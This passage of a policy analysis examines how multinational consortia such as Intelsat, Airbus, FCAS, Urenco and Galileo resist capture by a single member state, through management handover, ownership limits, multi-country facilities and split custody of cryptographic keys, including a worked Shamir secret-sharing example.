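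The Americans answered that companies everywhere act through agents, and that the arrangement had worked. They also mentioned contracts worth $25 million that the committee's chairman had signed in place of Comsat. Those contracts show that Intelsat could act without its manager, though only when the committee authorised somebody else, and they don't resolve the Swiss complaint about the contracts that Comsat did sign.

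Access to know-how was a related grievance. Forethought notes that, on paper, members had free access to all the inventions and technical data that Intelsat's work produced. The Swiss still reported difficulties over who held the patents and who owned the data. Even complete files would not have let another member run the system, since the British expected a new staff to need years of practice. The American delegation replied that Comsat welcomed engineers from other countries but that too few had been nominated. If that was true, the other members had neglected the easiest way to protect themselves, which was to place their own engineers at Comsat.

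Procurement divided the members. Some Western European governments wanted Intelsat to help build up their space industries, so they objected to Comsat partly because of who got the contracts. In the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Britain asked the other members to settle the right procurement policy first and only then consider whether certain countries needed "compensation". American firms led the field and would probably have won most of the contracts under any manager. But because Comsat, an American company, judged the bids, a losing foreign bidder could not tell whether it had lost on merit.

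Comsat also had its own interests in Washington. In December 1970 its president wrote to the State Department with concerns about American launches of other countries' regional satellites, mentioning talks with the Europeans in particular. The source for this is Johnson's reply, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. Comsat may have been defending a single global system, which was Intelsat's official aim. But as Intelsat's manager, it was raising concerns with one member's government about launches that other members wanted.

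### How management passed to Intelsat's own staff

The members' proposals ranged from adding a small secretariat alongside Comsat to replacing it completely. The Philippines suggested a transition of about two years. Britain wanted international management as a firm goal but was in no hurry, since a failed handover would damage everybody's telephone service. It proposed that two managements work side by side, with the new one taking over each task only once it could do it. Comsat would keep the staff for each task until then.

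The American fallback plan would have stopped well short of this. An international secretariat would do the administrative work and might give the governing body an independent appraisal of Comsat's performance. Comsat would keep the technical work under contract, and might separate the staff who cast the American vote from those who ran the satellites. Doyle and Miller thought it was too risky for the United States to let international civil servants run the technical side. They also preferred to leave the details to the governing body, partly because the United States would have "a larger voice" there than at the conference.

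The United States eventually conceded more than that. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, Comsat continued as a contractor for six years while Intelsat built up its own executive, led first by a secretary general and then by a director general who answered to the Board of Governors. The transfer was complete by early 1979. Santiago Astrain, a Chilean, was the first person to hold the top post.

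The 1964 treaty did not force this result, or the smaller voting share, on the United States, which gave way after years of European pressure. The Intelsat case is therefore good evidence that partners can remove a dominant member's firm from the management without breaking the service, but weaker evidence that they can do so against that member's will.

After 1979, Comsat remained the largest shareholder and the headquarters stayed in Washington. The permanent agreement told the director general to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still sell its services to Intelsat. American firms continued to build most of the satellites. Three Americans in a row ran Intelsat from the end of 1983, and two of them had come from Comsat.

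The Board did gain the power to dismiss the manager. In 1986 it removed Richard Colino, an American and former senior Comsat official who later pleaded guilty to defrauding Intelsat. The dismissal shows that the Board had real authority over its chief executive, though nobody tested whether it could have removed one for favouring his own country.

However, an independent manager could not change American policy. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest, which opened the way for American companies to compete with Intelsat.

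### Airbus before 2007: balance by pairing

Airbus began with several managers in Comsat's position. In 1970 its founders set it up as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form in which companies run a joint activity while remaining separate. France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus each held half. Spain's CASA took 4.2 percent in 1971 and British Aerospace took 20 percent in 1979, which left the French and German partners with 37.9 percent each.

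The partners made the large parts of the aircraft and sold them to the partnership, which sold the finished aircraft. They therefore wanted low prices for the parts as owners but high prices as suppliers. Each partner kept its real costs secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a given aircraft made money. No partner could command the others, but nobody could make a partner close a factory or cut a price.

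In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). DaimlerChrysler, the German car maker, held 30 percent. A French holding company held another 30 percent for the French state and the Lagardère group, and the Spanish state held about 5.5 percent. These core shareholders voted as a block, in which the French and German sides had equal power. The German government owned no shares and relied on DaimlerChrysler to look after its interests. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, kept a fifth of the Airbus business until EADS bought that stake in 2006.

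The founders also balanced the top jobs between France and Germany. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each case. This made it very difficult for either country to run the company alone, but it also let a manager in trouble with one boss look for support from the other.

The weakness became obvious in 2006, when EADS announced long delays to the A380, its largest airliner. Engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of the same design software, so cable bundles made in Hamburg did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse. By many accounts, national divisions inside the company slowed the reporting of bad news, though paired leadership didn't cause the mismatch itself. One co-chief executive and the head of Airbus resigned that summer, and the next head of Airbus left after about three months.

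In the same year, a Russian state bank bought about 5 percent of EADS, and Russian officials spoke of a larger role for their country. The French and German leaders refused to change how the company was governed, and Russia got no seat on the board. The stake was small, so this was only a mild test of the shareholders' pact, but it is one of the few times a state openly asked for influence and the existing owners refused.

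In July 2007 Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Nicolas Sarkozy agreed that EADS, the parent company of Airbus, would no longer have two chief executives and two chairmen. Louis Gallois, who was French, became sole chief executive, and Rüdiger Grube, who was German, became sole chairman. Thomas Enders, the German who had been co-chief executive with Gallois, went to run Airbus, with a French deputy. The board also gained more independent directors. However, the two governments still arranged who would hold each job and kept the nationalities in balance.

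### The failed merger with BAE

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems announced they were discussing a merger. EADS shareholders would have owned 60 percent of the new company and BAE shareholders 40 percent. The plan would have ended the shareholders' pact and given the governments special shares to guard against a hostile takeover. On October 10 the companies ended the talks, saying they could not reconcile the interests of the governments involved.

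Most accounts hold Germany mainly responsible. Merkel's government feared that jobs and decisions would move to France and Britain. It also wanted to hold as many shares as France and doubted that the merger offered Germany much. Managers at both companies indicated that they had not expected such firm opposition from Berlin.

The merger needed German support but might have failed even with it, because other obstacles were also serious. Britain wanted a firm limit on state shareholdings so that the United States would keep trusting BAE with defence contracts, but France refused to rule out buying more shares. BAE's largest shareholder, the fund manager Invesco, had also publicly criticised the deal.

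The German government had influence without a direct shareholding. Daimler and a group of banks, including the state-owned KfW, still held the German side's votes. The government's influence came from being a large customer, a lender to aircraft programmes, and one side of the Franco-German balance that the pact depended on. A limit on shareholdings would have done little to reduce influence from any of these sources.

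The episode showed that the arrangements of 2000 had kept any one state from commanding EADS partly by giving two states a veto. The veto applied to the company's future as well as its daily business, and the managers learned how strong it was only after they had negotiated a deal. The episode was not capture, since Germany neither took over EADS nor denied it to the others.

### The settlement of 2013

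The failure led the governments to agree on a new structure in December 2012, and the shareholders approved it in March 2013. It ended the old pact and the core shareholders' rights to name directors and veto the company's strategy. France and Germany were each to hold about 12 percent and Spain about 4 percent. Germany, which now held its shares through KfW, became an owner in its own right as these privileges ended.

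At the end of 2024, France and Germany each held just under 11 percent of the company, now called Airbus, and Spain held about 4 percent. The three states have undertaken to keep their combined stake below 30 percent, the level at which Dutch law, which governs the company, would normally require them to bid for all of it.

Airbus's articles of association also prevent any shareholder, alone or with allies, from holding more than 15 percent. A shareholder who exceeds the limit has to sell the excess within two weeks. Otherwise, the excess shares go to a foundation, and the shareholder loses the votes attached to them. The articles exempt the three states' joint holding, because it was above 15 percent from the start. They also exempt a bidder who wins at least 80 percent of the company in a public offer. The limit therefore prevents a gradual takeover but allows one that nearly all the owners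 want.

Board rules limit the control a member can gain through appointments. A majority of the directors, including the chairman, must be citizens of EU countries, and a majority of those must also live in the EU. No serving civil servant may be a director. Unlike the 2000 arrangement, which paired French and German posts, the rules don't reserve seats for citizens of either country. In practice, the pairing continued after the rule ended. When René Obermann, a German, became chairman in 2020, the chief executive was Guillaume Faury, who is French.

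Under separate security agreements with France and Germany, Airbus keeps certain sensitive military activities in a French and a German holding company. Each government may approve or reject, but not propose, the outside directors of its country's holding company, and some of these directors also sit on the main Airbus board. France has further rights over the business that makes its nuclear missiles, including an option to buy it if an outsider gains a large stake in Airbus. These agreements let each state protect the assets it cares about most, which probably made it easier to give up a veto over the rest of the company.

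The states can still block some resolutions if they vote together. At a shareholders' meeting where 70 percent of the shares vote, their combined stake of 25.7 percent makes up about 37 percent of the votes cast, enough to defeat any resolution that needs a two-thirds majority. France or Germany alone would have about 15 percent, too little to block one. The settlement thus replaced two separate vetoes with one that the governments can use only if they agree.

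It is harder to say whether this has stopped capture. Before 2013 the arrangements worked mainly by giving each large state the power to obstruct. Since then Airbus has looked much more like an ordinary company, but there is no known case of the 15 percent limit or the board rules stopping a determined attempt by a government to take it over, so they are untested by the standard used for the other protections. Germany also still has the leverage it used in 2012, because its government remains a customer and a lender. That leverage would matter again if Airbus proposed another merger on that scale.

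### The collapse of FCAS

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was an attempt by France, Germany and Spain to build a fighter jet with supporting drones and a secure data network called the combat cloud. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched it in 2017. The two main companies were Airbus, representing Germany and Spain, and Dassault Aviation, representing France. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) dates their handshake to 2018.

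In June 2026 Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave up on the fighter, according to Rinke (2026) in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The whole project would have cost about €100 billion. After nine years and €4 billion, it had not produced a prototype, according to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026).

The partners had given Dassault the lead on the aircraft, but they also planned to divide the work equally among the three countries. Airbus represented two of them, so it had twice Dassault's weight in joint decisions. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained for years that his company could not lead on those terms, and wanted the power to choose suppliers and settle the design. Airbus replied that Dassault was trying to rewrite an agreement it had signed. Each company could obstruct the other, and the contract gave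 no one the authority to make the final decision.

Both governments blamed this dispute. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, a fuller Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes German officials on a deadlock between the arms firms. It also quotes Macron's office on the companies' failure to agree, and lists control of the next phase and access to intellectual property among the points in dispute. The German metalworkers' union, IG Metall, welcomed the decision and said it had been clear for months that the two companies could not cooperate as equals.

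There are reasons not to accept this explanation entirely. France wanted a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said that Germany needed neither capability. He had also openly questioned whether a new piloted fighter still made sense for the German air force. Blaming the companies suited both leaders because it spared them saying that their countries wanted different aircraft. Officials were already looking for a face-saving arrangement in which work on the combat cloud would continue under the old name.

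The two disputes were hard to separate. A carrier aircraft needs a stronger undercarriage and has to meet limits on size and weight. These requirements raise its cost or reduce its performance for an air force that never uses carriers. Whoever led the design would decide many of these compromises, so conceding the lead also meant conceding much of the specification. If Germany and France had wanted the same aircraft, the leadership dispute would have been mostly about jobs and patents, which governments can often settle with money.

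The leadership dispute was therefore probably the immediate cause, because the programme stopped when the companies could not agree on how to run the next phase, but it was probably not enough by itself. A German government that badly wanted the aircraft would have had strong reasons to press Airbus to compromise, and Merz was unsure whether he wanted it at all. France also left the Eurofighter project in the 1980s, which suggests that the difficulty predates the dispute between these two companies.

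FCAS differs from Airbus in a way that seems important. The Airbus partners eventually put their factories and engineers into one company, whose chief executive could settle disputes between the Hamburg and Toulouse sites. The FCAS partners left theirs in two rival companies and tried to balance them by contract. This protected each country from control by another, at least formally, but the partners never had a joint aircraft.

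The collapse is also weak evidence about the limits on state ownership in Airbus. France owned as much of Airbus as Germany did and had a strong motive to make the company give way to Dassault, but Airbus did not give way. This is consistent with the view that France's shares no longer let it command the company, though there is no public evidence that France tried to use them in this way. It is equally consistent with a less reassuring explanation, that Airbus's defence business answered mainly to the German government, which was to buy the aircraft. By October 2026, Faury was saying that Airbus could join the British, Japanese and Italian fighter consortium, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026).

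## Placing facilities in several countries

Limits on ownership cannot move a factory. Whoever holds the shares, the government of the country where a plant stands controls the police, the permits and the roads around it. Consortia therefore often spread their facilities over several countries. How much this helps depends on what each site does, and people often confuse three quite different layouts:

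- Duplicate sites each do the whole job, so if the members lose one, the others carry on.
- Complementary sites each do one part of the job, so the system needs all of them.
- A single site does everything in one country, as Eurodif's plant in France did.

Suppose that countries A, B and C share an enrichment system, and A's government takes over whatever stands on its soil.

| Layout | What A gains by seizing its site | What A can stop by closing it | What B and C can still run |
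|---|---|---|---|
| Single site, in A | The whole system | The whole system | Nothing |
| Duplicate sites | A complete but smaller system | A third of the output | Two thirds of the output |
| Complementary sites | One part, useless alone | The whole system | Nothing |

Duplicate sites make it hard for one host to stop the system, but they give every host a complete plant worth seizing. With complementary sites, no host gains much from a seizure, but any host can stop the whole system. Three duplicate sites resemble a one-of-three key threshold, and three complementary sites resemble a three-of-three threshold.

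Duplicate sites protect the other members fully only if they have capacity to spare. If *n* equal sites must still meet all the demand after losing *r* of them, each needs a capacity of 1/(*n* − *r*) of demand, and together they need

*n* / (*n* − *r*).

To keep their normal capacity after losing one of three equal sites, the members must pay for 50% more capacity than they normally use. With five sites, they pay for 25% more. Adding sites lowers the cost of spare capacity, but it also gives more governments a plant to seize and more people access to its secrets.

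### Urenco's plants and the Joint Committee

Urenco comes closest to the duplicate layout. According to Hansard (1969), the official record of the British Parliament, the founders planned an enrichment company based in Britain, a contractor based in Germany to design and build the plants, and plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. A third plant opened at Gronau in Germany in 1985, and, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013), a fourth opened in New Mexico in 2010.

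In a history of Urenco written for Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear documentation centre, Bannink describes the European plants as more or less national until 1993, with Urenco as their joint sales office. Since then, the British, Dutch and German shareholders have each owned a third of every plant.

The industry measures a plant's capacity in tonnes of separative work, the effort needed to separate the isotopes. Bannink gives about 5,200 tonnes a year for Almelo, 4,900 for New Mexico and 4,600 for Capenhurst, all around 2018. Gronau has 3,400, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). On these figures, losing Almelo would remove more than a quarter of Urenco's capacity. The company is now expanding, which suggests that the other plants have little spare capacity.

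The plants are also becoming less alike. Capenhurst is to get a line for uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which some new reactor designs need. Unless another plant adds such a line, Britain will be the only host country producing that fuel.

Urenco's plants all get their centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with the French firm Orano. Bannink describes the installed machines as black boxes whose technology the plant operators cannot examine. Because the duplicate plants share this supplier, a host country that broke away would struggle to replace its machines.

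The three governments supervise all this through a Joint Committee, which they created in the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. Under the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), each government has one vote, decisions must be unanimous, and the chair rotates each year. The committee approves the location of major installations and any transfer of information, equipment or materials outside the three countries. It can also give the companies binding orders.

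Each government thus has a veto, but none can impose a decision on the others. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when no decision is made. An export outside the three countries needs approval, so one government can stop it. Supply within the three countries goes ahead by default. The companies must do their best to fill every order from a customer there, and must fill it if the customer's country covers any missing finance. On paper, a member can keep Urenco's uranium from outsiders but not from its partners.

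### The dispute over Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power plants in Brazil and to transfer the technology for the whole fuel cycle. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts the value at about 12 billion marks, a record for a German export. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Urenco was to enrich fuel for the reactors, and Bannink reports that the Dutch government agreed to this in the Joint Committee in March 1976. The order required a much larger plant at Almelo.

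Dutch politicians then had second thoughts, mainly about the plutonium that Brazil could extract from spent fuel and use in a bomb. Their government asked for stricter rules on storing the plutonium. Britain and West Germany thought the existing terms were good enough, and Brazil refused conditions it considered discriminatory. In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted a compromise. Brazil would store the plutonium under IAEA rules if the agency had any by the time storage was needed, and otherwise the three governments and Brazil would work out their own. Within weeks the Dutch parliament rejected the compromise. It approved the expansion of Almelo but demanded a firmer agreement before Urenco delivered any fuel.

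The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) called Dutch leverage "slight" because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil regardless. The partners could also have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had refused to enlarge Almelo. West German businessmen were disappointed that the Dutch hadn't refused, because they wanted an excuse to push them out of Urenco and build at Gronau. The *Daily* predicted that the partners would supply Brazil by themselves if necessary, even if that destroyed the consortium. Bannink adds that both partners threatened not to continue the treaty after its first ten years ended in 1981.

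The Dutch parliament approved the sale in June 1978, avoiding a break, even though some 45,000 or more people had demonstrated against it in Almelo in March. In letters published in Tractatenblad (1978), the Dutch treaty series, the Dutch and Brazilian governments promised to work for an IAEA system for storing plutonium and provided for storage of all plutonium from Urenco's fuel if that system did not exist in time. Brazil had already accepted a similar outline in January, according to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*, so the parliament's resistance probably gained it little.

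By early 1980 Urenco had signed the contract with Nuclebras, the Brazilian state company. Until then it had supplied only the three member countries (Hansard 1980). Bannink reports an announcement in April 1981 that Capenhurst, not Almelo, would do the enrichment for Brazil. According to Hansard, a British minister had already mentioned exports from the United Kingdom to Brazil in 1978, so the partners may have planned to use both plants.

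The Dutch had a veto over the sale, and British politicians took such vetoes seriously. In March 1978 a member of Parliament asked Tony Benn, the energy secretary, whether he would use the British one against exports to Brazil. Hansard (1978) records that Benn answered that there was "no need for a veto" and did not dispute that he had one. But the Dutch government had consented to the sale two years before its parliament objected. After consenting, its main remaining option was to threaten to delay the Dutch plant at Almelo. Its partners had another plant in England and wanted a third in Germany, so delaying Almelo would have lost the Dutch business without stopping the sale.

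This is the best evidence from any of these bodies that duplicate sites weaken a host's power to block. The evidence is limited because the Dutch never used their veto, and a government that had refused in 1976 might have been much more successful at blocking. The result was also not necessarily good, since the Dutch parliament was trying to keep bomb material from a dictatorship and the other sites helped its partners get around it.

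The parliament also failed to keep enrichment out of West Germany. It had approved the larger plant at Almelo on the assumption that this would prevent enrichment there. Bannink cites secret Joint Committee agreements of 1974 and 1977 that allowed a German plant once Urenco's total capacity reached 2,000 tonnes. In February 1979 Benn told the British Parliament that the governments had agreed to a German company and an eventual plant at Gronau, according to Hansard (1979), although they had so far approved only 1,000 tonnes at Almelo and Capenhurst together. A unanimity rule protects governments from each other, but they can still make agreements without their parliaments' knowledge.

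### Britain's request of 2026

A host country may also want to use the shared technology for its own purposes. On June 29, 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish production of reactor fuel for defence. In practice, this means fuel for British submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium.

*United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) examines the partners' options. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but not from making submarine fuel. The Panel thinks the partners would be unlikely to let Urenco make that fuel at Capenhurst. A separate British plant would be easier, because the treaty reserves only the commercial use of centrifuges for the joint companies, and the Joint Committee has no explicit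 power to deny centrifuges to a member. The Netherlands, Germany or France could still block the supply of centrifuges by having its representatives at ETC vote against it.

The Dutch government has shown no sign of wanting to. On the day of the announcement, the foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence when Urenco began, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate (Berendsen 2026, *Ontwikkelingen Urenco Verenigd Koninkrijk*). The Panel could not establish whether anyone had put that reservation in writing. Bannink quotes a Dutch member of parliament who said much the same in 1982, when Britain was planning a section at Capenhurst for submarine fuel. That section opened in 1984 but never made highly enriched uranium.

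As of July 2026, Germany had not commented publicly. No partner has objected, so this is not capture. But a vote inside a jointly owned supplier is a weaker barrier than a treaty prohibition, and it works only if a partner is willing to use it against an ally.

### The theft of the centrifuge designs

Every additional site, contractor and national security service gives a thief another way in. Suppose each site has a chance *p* of a serious leak in a given year, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* sites that all hold the full secret is

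1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a thief has a 2 percent chance of stealing the secret from any one site, keeping it at three sites raises the chance of theft to 5.9 percent. If each site held a different third of the secret, a thief would need all three, and the chance would fall to 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But the sites would have to keep their parts from each other, which is difficult for engineers who are developing one machine together.

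Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the plant at Almelo, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). He later worked there briefly as a translator. He copied centrifuge designs, left for Pakistan in 1975 and did not return. Pakistan built its enrichment programme with what he had taken, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

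In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, explained to Parliament how the controls had failed. The three governments had agreed on common minimum security rules, but each applied them in its own country. Nationals of other countries needed the Joint Committee's express consent to see confidential information, and the Dutch never asked for it in Khan's case. They also didn't tell the committee when he left. They gave their partners an interim report in June 1979, after Britain had asked about press stories.

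Because of the delay, Britain may have been slower to control exports of the inverters that regulate the speed of centrifuges. A British company shipped about 20 of them to Pakistan in August 1978, and Britain, which had not known about Khan, brought in export controls that autumn.

The stolen material included German as well as Dutch designs. *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites diplomats who said the centrifuge equipment inspectors found in Libya followed designs from both Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate. A likely reason, based on Bannink's history, is that Urenco's engineers gave up on the Dutch centrifuge in 1973 and Almelo switched to a German one. Because the partners shared their designs, a leak in one country also exposed work from another.

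Khan's theft doesn't show that a single site would have been safe, because one plant with the same careless contractor could have leaked too. The failure may not have been entirely Dutch. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the Netherlands had let Khan go twice under pressure from the CIA. A second theft strengthens the argument about exposure. In the late 1980s, former employees of a German shareholder copied blueprints of a newer centrifuge at the office of Urenco's German partner and sold them to Iraq. Thieves had by then taken secrets in two of the three countries without needing to break into an enrichment plant.

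### Galileo's paired centres

Galileo has two control centres, at Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich and at Fucino in central Italy. At first, the German centre controlled the satellites and the Italian one produced the navigation data that the satellites broadcast, so each host country had a veto, at least in theory. The operators later removed those vetoes by equipping each centre to take over the other's work.

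Duplicate facilities protect against a host country only to the extent that they are independent of each other, and Galileo's were not fully independent. In July 2019 its navigation service failed for about six days. The responsible EU agency blamed an equipment malfunction that had affected both centres. No government was involved, but if a fault can affect both sites, a hostile host might also be able to disrupt the other site from its own.

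A separate pair of centres monitors Galileo's security and manages access to its encrypted service for governments. The main centre is at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris, and its backup was to be at Swanwick in southern England. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, the European Commission and the member states decided to move the backup to a site near Madrid. They made that decision in January 2018, two years before Britain left.

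The EU could do this fairly easily because the main centre was in France, so the service did not depend on Swanwick, and there was plenty of time to build a replacement. Britain did not try to keep the centre, and would have gained little by doing so, because a backup is useless without the satellites and the rest of the network. The case is therefore some evidence of how an orderly departure can work, but very little evidence of what would happen in a seizure.

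Leaving the EU hurt Britain more than it hurt Galileo. Britain had helped pay for the system, but it lost its right to take part in the secure service as a member. The government announced plans for a British satellite navigation system in 2018 and dropped them in 2020. A host has little bargaining power if the other members can replace its site. If Swanwick had been the only security centre, the EU would probably have had to negotiate over it.

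### Airbus's divided production

Airbus plants in different countries make complementary parts of its airliners. Most of the wings come from Broughton in Wales, factories at Hamburg and Saint-Nazaire supply large sections of the fuselage, and Spanish and German plants make the tail. Airbus flies many of these parts between countries in specially built transport aircraft. It has final assembly lines for the A320 family in several countries, including France, Germany, China and the United States, but assembles the large A330 and A350 only in Toulouse.

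Britain could in theory stop most Airbus production by withholding the wings. It has never tried, although its government has twice been at odds with the project. The government withdrew from the programme in 1969, but work at the British site continued. The partners wanted Hawker Siddeley's wing, so the manufacturer stayed on as a subcontractor, using its own money and more from West Germany.

During the Brexit debate, Airbus put pressure on Britain. In January 2019 its chief executive, Thomas Enders, warned that the company might place future wing work elsewhere if the country left the EU without a deal. Moving a wing factory takes many years, so the threat applied to the next aircraft rather than the current one. A government that withheld wings would have faced the same threat, and would have put thousands of its own citizens out of work in the meantime.

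Hosts have used their influence to win or keep work. In February 2007 Airbus had to postpone announcing a restructuring plan because the French and German sides could not agree on who would build which parts of the A350. When the plan came out, it spread 10,000 job cuts over four countries, with 4,300 in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain. Placing facilities in several countries leads to regular bargaining of this kind, which consortia probably face far more often than a stoppage.

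The costs can be large. After the A380's cable bundles from Hamburg failed to fit in Toulouse, Airbus's parent company estimated in October 2006 that the delays would cut its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. National work-sharing cannot explain all of that loss, since the immediate cause was incompatible software. Boeing chose its suppliers for the 787 without having to satisfy owner governments, and it still delivered the first aircraft more than three years late. Dividing a complicated machine among distant factories seems to be expensive whoever does it. Governments add to the expense when they prevent the company from moving work to the cheapest location.

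No host country is known to have closed its part of Airbus to force a decision on the others, probably because the closure would immediately hurt the host itself and the others could retaliate with their own. This deterrent is weaker if a host cares more about the dispute than about the jobs at its sites, and it would be much weaker in a project whose sites employ few people.

### Intelsat's ground stations

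Intelsat needed sites in several countries for a physical reason. Its satellites kept a fixed position above the equator, and an antenna can reach such a satellite only if it stands above the horizon. This is the case when

cos(latitude) × cos(difference in longitude) > 0.15,

where the latitude is the station's and the difference is between the station and the satellite. Intelsat leased tracking and command stations from their owners. In the 1970s the main ones were at Andover in Maine, Paumalu in Hawaii, Fucino in Italy and Carnarvon in Western Australia. Applying the condition to satellites over the middle of each ocean gives the following:

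| Satellites over | Stations that could reach them |
|---|---|
| Atlantic | Andover, Fucino |
| Indian Ocean | Fucino, Carnarvon |
| Pacific | Paumalu, Carnarvon |

Two stations in different countries covered each ocean, so no single host could cut off a satellite by closing its antennas. The United States could not reach the Indian Ocean satellites from its own two stations. If Italy and Australia had acted together, Intelsat would have lost contact with those satellites until it found another station.

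However, Intelsat's commands came from a control centre in Washington, and the stations abroad relayed them to the satellites. Italy or Australia could have interrupted the link but could not easily have steered a satellite, whereas the American government had the control centre on its territory. No host is known to have used a station as leverage, so the arrangement remained untested against either kind of interference.

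### When spreading sites protects against a host

Several conditions have to hold together:

- The remaining sites can carry the load, or can take it over before stocks run out.
- They do not all depend on a supplier, control centre or software system in the same country.
- The other members can move the work without the host's consent. Under the Treaty of Almelo a new site needs a unanimous vote, so they should have the replacement approved before the quarrel begins.
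- A seized site loses its value without the others, because it needs spare parts, fuel or commands that they can withhold.
- The host cannot get what it wants by copying.

The first and fourth conditions tend to conflict, since a site that can replace the others can usually also work without them. Urenco addressed this by duplicating the plants and keeping centrifuge manufacturing separate. Centrifuges last for many years, so a plant can run for a long time without new ones, but not indefinitely.

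The last condition is the hardest to meet when the asset is information. The members could move Brazil's order from Almelo to Capenhurst, but they could not get Khan's drawings back. For the same reason, a data centre that holds a complete AI model is the riskiest kind of duplicate site, and adding more of them protects the service much better than it protects the model.

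## Split custody of cryptographic keys

Whoever seizes a control centre also needs the cryptographic keys that its equipment depends on. A key is a large number, usually more than a hundred binary digits long, that a computer combines with data by a fixed procedure. Depending on the procedure, a key can control:

- Reading data. Whoever hands out the keys to an encrypted signal or file decides who can use it.
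- Commanding a machine. A ground station computes a code from each command and a secret key. The satellite repeats the computation and ignores any command whose code doesn't match.
- Certifying that an instruction is genuine. The signer computes a digital signature with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot produce one.

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key is used for. If a satellite's command key is stolen, the owners can send the satellite a new one if they reach it before the thief locks them out, but replacing a stolen decryption key does not protect data that somebody has already decrypted.

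Anyone who sees a whole key can copy it, as Khan copied the centrifuge designs. Split custody is meant to prevent anyone from seeing the whole key, or at least from using it alone.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Simply cutting the key into pieces works badly. If three members each hold a third of a 120-digit binary key, any two of them have only 40 digits left to guess. That is about a trillion possibilities, which a computer can search. And if one member loses its piece, the others may be unable to recover the key.

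The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved both problems in *How to share a secret* (1979). George Blakley independently invented a different method in the same year, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*. Shamir's method relies on a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. To share a secret *s* among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it:

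1. Choose a prime number *p* larger than both *s* and *n*. Do all arithmetic modulo *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*.
2. Choose *k* − 1 random numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁ between 0 and *p* − 1, and form the polynomial *q*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹. The secret is the constant term, so *q*(0) = *s*.
3. Give holder number *i* the value *q*(*i*) as its share, then destroy the polynomial.
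4. To recover the secret, any *k* holders pool their points, work out the only such polynomial that passes through them, and calculate its value at zero.

If any two of three holders, A, B and C, should be able to act, the polynomial is a straight line. With *p* = 11, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3, it is *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. Each share is the remainder when *q*(*x*) is divided by *p*. A's share is 10, from *q*(1) = 10; B's is 2, from *q*(2) = 13; and C's is 5, from *q*(3) = 16.

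If A and B meet, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. The change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from A's 10 gives the secret, 7. A and C are two steps apart, with a total change of −5, or 6 modulo 11. Half of that is again 3, so they also get 7.

On its own, A knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Because the slope was random, all eleven are equally likely, just as they were before A received a share, so more computing power would not help. The same argument works for any *k* because holders with *k* − 1 shares can fit exactly one polynomial to each possible secret.

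The remainders are essential. In ordinary arithmetic with positive numbers, A's share of 10 would reveal that the secret was no larger than 10.

The method still needs a dealer to choose the key and hand out the shares, and the dealer knows the whole key. In a consortium the dealer would probably be the operator, so a firm in Comsat's position could keep a copy. The members can avoid this by creating the key together. Each member chooses a secret and a polynomial, and sends every other member one point on the polynomial. Each then adds the points it received to its own point. The totals are shares of a key equal to the sum of all the secrets, and nobody has ever seen that key. Cryptographers have since added checks that expose a member who sends inconsistent points.

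### Threshold signatures

Shamir's method protects a key in storage but exposes it during use. To sign a document, *k* holders enter their shares into a machine that rebuilds the key. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key and sign without them. In a consortium, the machine must be on some member's territory, which brings back the problem of the host state.

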